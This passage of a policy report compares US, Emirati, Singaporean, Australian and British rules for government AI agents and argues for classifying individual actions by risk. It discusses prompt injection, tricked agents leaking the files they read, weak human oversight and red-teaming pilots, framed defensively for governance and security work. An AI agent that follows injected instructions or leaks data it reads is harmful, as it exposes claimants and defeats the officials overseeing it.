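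The memorandum does not ban sensitive uses. It attaches conditions to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they were following seven minimum practices:

1. test the AI before deployment;
2. assess its impact;
3. monitor its performance;
4. train the people who use it;
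5. provide human oversight;
6. offer remedies or appeals;
7. consult users and the public.

An agency must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. None of the seven practices specifically addresses prompt injection or messages between agents, although an agency could include both in its tests. Requiring human oversight is also less strict than requiring a human to approve each action.

The definition is poorly suited to security problems because it is based on what the AI's output decides rather than on what the agent can access, which determines the damage if it is hijacked. If an agent only searches confidential files for an official, its output may not be a principal basis for any decision, yet the agent could leak every file it opens. General federal security rules still apply to such an agent, including the requirement that an official authorise each information system before use.

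Agencies can also interpret "principal basis" narrowly. OMB presumes that AI used in federal hiring is high-impact, but in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI helping to evaluate applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). A benefits agency could make the same argument about an agent that only prepares a case. The argument is weak if the official reads only the agent's summary, and OMB states that a use can be high-impact even with human oversight.

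Agencies can be excused from the minimum practices in two ways. A pilot is exempt if it is small and short, the agency's chief AI officer has certified it, and the agency applies the practices where practicable. People should be able to opt in or out of the pilot "when possible". The tax agency's fraud pilot shows why OMB included that qualification, since an agency could not reasonably let people suspected of fraud choose how it examines them. For other uses, the chief AI officer can waive a practice that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report each waiver to OMB within 30 days and review it every year.

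An agency's chief AI officer has to promote AI as well as oversee compliance and decide on waivers. Langevin (2026) explains in *Who Governs Government AI?* that the reviewer of each high-impact use works inside the agency but did not help develop the system. Langevin expects uneven results because small agencies often lack the specialist staff that large departments have. One small agency, which supervises offenders in Washington, was still writing its waiver procedure when it published its compliance plan. The problem predates the current rules, as Langevin shows by citing a 2023 study in which researchers could verify fewer than 40% of the actions that earlier federal AI policies had required.

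OMB's later memorandum on language models, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), requires contracts to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality. It expires after two years unless OMB extends it. By early July 2026, no title on OMB's list of memoranda mentioned AI agents, although two concerned software security and the logging of network activity, which both matter for agents.

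### The tax agency's internal policy

The US tax agency has turned OMB's instructions into detailed rules. In February, the IRS (2026) adopted a policy that applies to all its employees, contractors and vendors. Its definition of AI includes "an intelligent software agent", so it covers agents. The policy presumes that AI is high-impact if it decides on benefits, detects fraud against government services or influences who gets audited.

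The manager responsible for a use can overrule that presumption but has to give written reasons. A team of specialists from several departments reviews those reasons, and a board makes the final decision. Only the Treasury's chief AI officer can grant a waiver. This check is more thorough than OMB requires, although the official who oversees the process also has the job of promoting AI at the agency.

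The policy's rules for generative AI seem to be written for employees using a chat tool. Staff may not use any AI output in government business without "direct human review", and they can lose their jobs for breaking the rule. The IRS plans to use an agent to sort scanned post. If the rule were applied literally to that agent, a person would have to check where every letter went, and the agent would save little work. The policy leaves unclear whether a tool call counts as an "output". If the IRS decides that it doesn't, the rule won't restrain the actions that agents take through tool calls.

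The IRS requires audit trails whenever AI accesses or processes sensitive data, and it keeps prompt logs for a year, long enough to investigate an attack reported months later, like the one on the Education Department's website. Its AI policy lists resistance to "adversarial manipulation" among its principles and refers staff to the agency's general security manual, but it has no specific rule on injected instructions or on what one agent may accept from another.

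Vendors must tell an agency before they add new AI features to a product it already uses. This rule is useful for managing AI agents because an update could turn a search tool into one that changes records.

### CAISI's request for information

In January 2026, CAISI, the government's own AI testing body, published NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* to ask developers, users and researchers about threats to agents and defences against them. The questions covered indirect prompt injection, risks specific to multi-agent systems, human approval of consequential actions and ways to undo what an agent has done. CAISI also asked how mature each method was in research and in practice, which suggests that it did not consider the answers settled.

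The request covered only agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves. It therefore left out most tools that only advise, including those that could make an official's summary of a case misleading.

Comments on CAISI's request for information closed on 9 March. They will inform voluntary guidelines, according to NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, so the guidelines will not bind agencies unless OMB or Congress adopts them. CAISI also started an AI Agent Standards Initiative and held sessions on barriers to AI adoption, according to Pillsbury (2026), a law firm. NIST's work on agent identity and security controls is part of the same effort and is also unfinished.

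### Rules and targets in the United Arab Emirates

The UAE has targets for AI adoption, but it also has a *National Artificial Intelligence Security Policy*, from its Cyber Security Council, which sets minimum requirements for AI in the country, apparently for companies as well as ministries. Organisations must keep an inventory of their AI systems, control access to training data, prepare for attacks on AI and make sure humans oversee critical decisions. The council's public summary doesn't mention prompt injection or messages between agents by name, or identify who checks compliance.

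The better-known figure, that at least 90% of agentic models and systems should run in secure government infrastructure, is a target in the November strategy rather than a security rule. Gokulan lists it beside goals for training and speed. The target counts systems, so a government could meet it even if its most sensitive agent ran outside that infrastructure.

Official descriptions of human control in the UAE have changed. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI to take over half of UAE public sector* says the plan in April was for agents to run workflows "without human intervention". The Week's *Human-centric AI* later described a model in which officials keep responsibility for "consequential matters". The two descriptions are compatible if agents handle routine steps and officials make the important decisions, but then somebody has to decide whether a tax adjustment or a supplier's disqualification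 is consequential.

The people who make that judgement will probably have a stake in the answer. Each federal body has an implementation team under its minister or head that deploys the agents and develops the measures of success, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE Advances Agentic AI Agenda With Federal Framework for Ministries*. The government monitors progress centrally and promises a phased roll-out based on "continuous performance and impact assessment", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*. But each team has 90 days to launch its first service, which gives it a strong reason to judge its chosen task safe.

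### Singapore, Australia and the United Kingdom

In January 2026, Singapore published a voluntary governance framework specifically for agents. It advises organisations to limit which tools and data an agent can access before deploying it, and to set checkpoints where a person approves high-stakes or irreversible actions. Unlike the Five Eyes guidance, it focuses more on containing the risk of sensitive uses than on ruling those uses out.

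Australia's policy on the responsible use of AI in government binds most federal departments, but not defence or the intelligence agencies. The version that took effect in December 2025 requires departments to have accountable officials, publish statements about their AI use and assess the impact of certain uses. Departments largely assess themselves, and separate government rules cover technical security.

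Britain's AI Playbook, which the government published for its own staff in February 2025, warns about prompt injection and calls for meaningful human control. Data protection law is stronger than this guidance because it lets people contest a significant decision that a computer made alone and have a person review it. An outside regulator enforces this right against both public bodies and companies, but people can use it only if they know about the decision.

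The table compares the four documents with the most direct bearing on the agents described here.

| Document | Whom it binds | Prompt injection | Messages between agents | Human approval | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five Eyes guidance | Nobody | Input checks and filters | Encryption, signatures and a registry | Before any high-impact action | Each organisation |
| White House memorandum of 2025 | US executive agencies | No specific practice | No specific practice | Oversight of high-impact uses | The agency's chief AI officer, then the budget office |
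| US tax agency's policy | Its staff, contractors and vendors | No specific rule | No specific rule | Review of generative AI output | An internal team and board, with waivers from the Treasury |
| Emirati security policy | Organisations using AI in the country | Defences against attacks on AI in general | Not in the public summary | Oversight of critical decisions | Not in the public summary |

An American benefits agency could therefore meet every condition in the White House memorandum and still do what two other federal agencies, CISA and NSA, have advised against.

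### The case for reading the advice strictly

The main argument for the strict reading is that the evidence on agent security is weak. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners write that gaps in current tests can make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". If so, a good test score alone can't show that an agent is low-risk. The published figures also come mostly from coding, browsing and simulated office work, so they are weak evidence of how securely an agent would handle letters to a benefits office.

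Public bodies also can't undo some of the harm, such as a leaked address or the months that a family spent in temporary housing.

Agents are also hard to withdraw. The guidance advises organisations to reduce an agent's autonomy when something goes wrong, but this works only if people are available to take over the work. An office that has cut staff because of the agent may have to keep the agent running while it looks for the fault. This is a strong reason to keep trained staff during the first years, even though that removes much of the saving.

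### The case for wider use

In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, said staff and budget cuts had made keeping a human in the loop "untenable". Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that Rojas wants AI tools to "do the work, and then report back to us". He would allow this only with minimal privileges, continuous monitoring, a good risk management framework and well-separated networks.

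Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, took the opposite view at the same event. He favours keeping people in the loop and compared using AI to giving a child a gun, where the adult remains responsible for the consequences.

Rojas is right that an office can't review everything, and the shortage of reviewers is a good reason to replace approvals with limits that software enforces. But the shortage doesn't make an agent safer. Where a person's judgement is the main defence, as with a disputed benefit claim, it is a reason not to use an agent that can take actions.

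Delay harms people too. Suppose the benefits office had no agents and enough staff to process only 35,000 of its 40,000 daily claims. After 180 days, 900,000 claims would be waiting, and a new claimant would wait nearly four weeks. An agent that sorted and summarised letters might close the gap without issuing any payments. But a strict reading of "non-sensitive" would forbid even that, because the letters contain personal information.

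Existing systems also make serious mistakes, as the Robodebt and Michigan cases showed, so it is fair to compare an agent with the process it replaces. But average accuracy is a poor guide to security. An agent could make half as many honest mistakes as the staff and still be easier to defraud, because an attacker can reuse a letter that has tricked it.

The best argument for wider use is that agencies need some experience with agents before they can judge them. Joe Croghan of the US National Institutes of Health said at the same event that AI had helped his institute reach the point of failure within days instead of months. He added that a research body tolerates a good deal of risk, which a benefits office can't do when people rely on it to pay their rent.

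An office may also learn very little about attacks from a pilot. If one claim in a thousand contained an attack, a pilot with 500 claims would have a 61% chance of receiving none. The office would then have measured speed and accuracy but not security. It should hire people to attack the pilot, starting with copies of old cases so that a successful attack does not harm a claimant.

### Classifying actions instead of departments

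Both sides have a point, partly because "tax", "benefits" and "procurement" each cover many kinds of work. Within a single claim, the benefits office could let an agent sort a letter into a fixed category, provided the agent can't send the contents anywhere. It could also let an agent calculate an award from register data and have an official approve it. Changing a bank account, stopping a benefit and disclosing an address need much stricter controls, because a mistake can do serious harm or be impossible to undo.

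This departs from the literal advice because the agent that sorts letters still reads sensitive information. Doing so is reasonable if ordinary software blocks every way the agent could leak what it reads or change a record. It is not reasonable for an agent that pays claimants without approval, and the evidence so far supports the six agencies on that point.

Someone who gains nothing from a fast launch should also check the classification. Chief AI officers and ministerial teams have been told to expand the use of AI, so they should not be the only ones to decide which actions are low-risk. Many governments already have auditors who could do this. In the United States, for example, the inspector general who found the flaws in the tax agency's access controls could review a sample of the actions the agency classified as low-risk, before an agent starts carrying them out.
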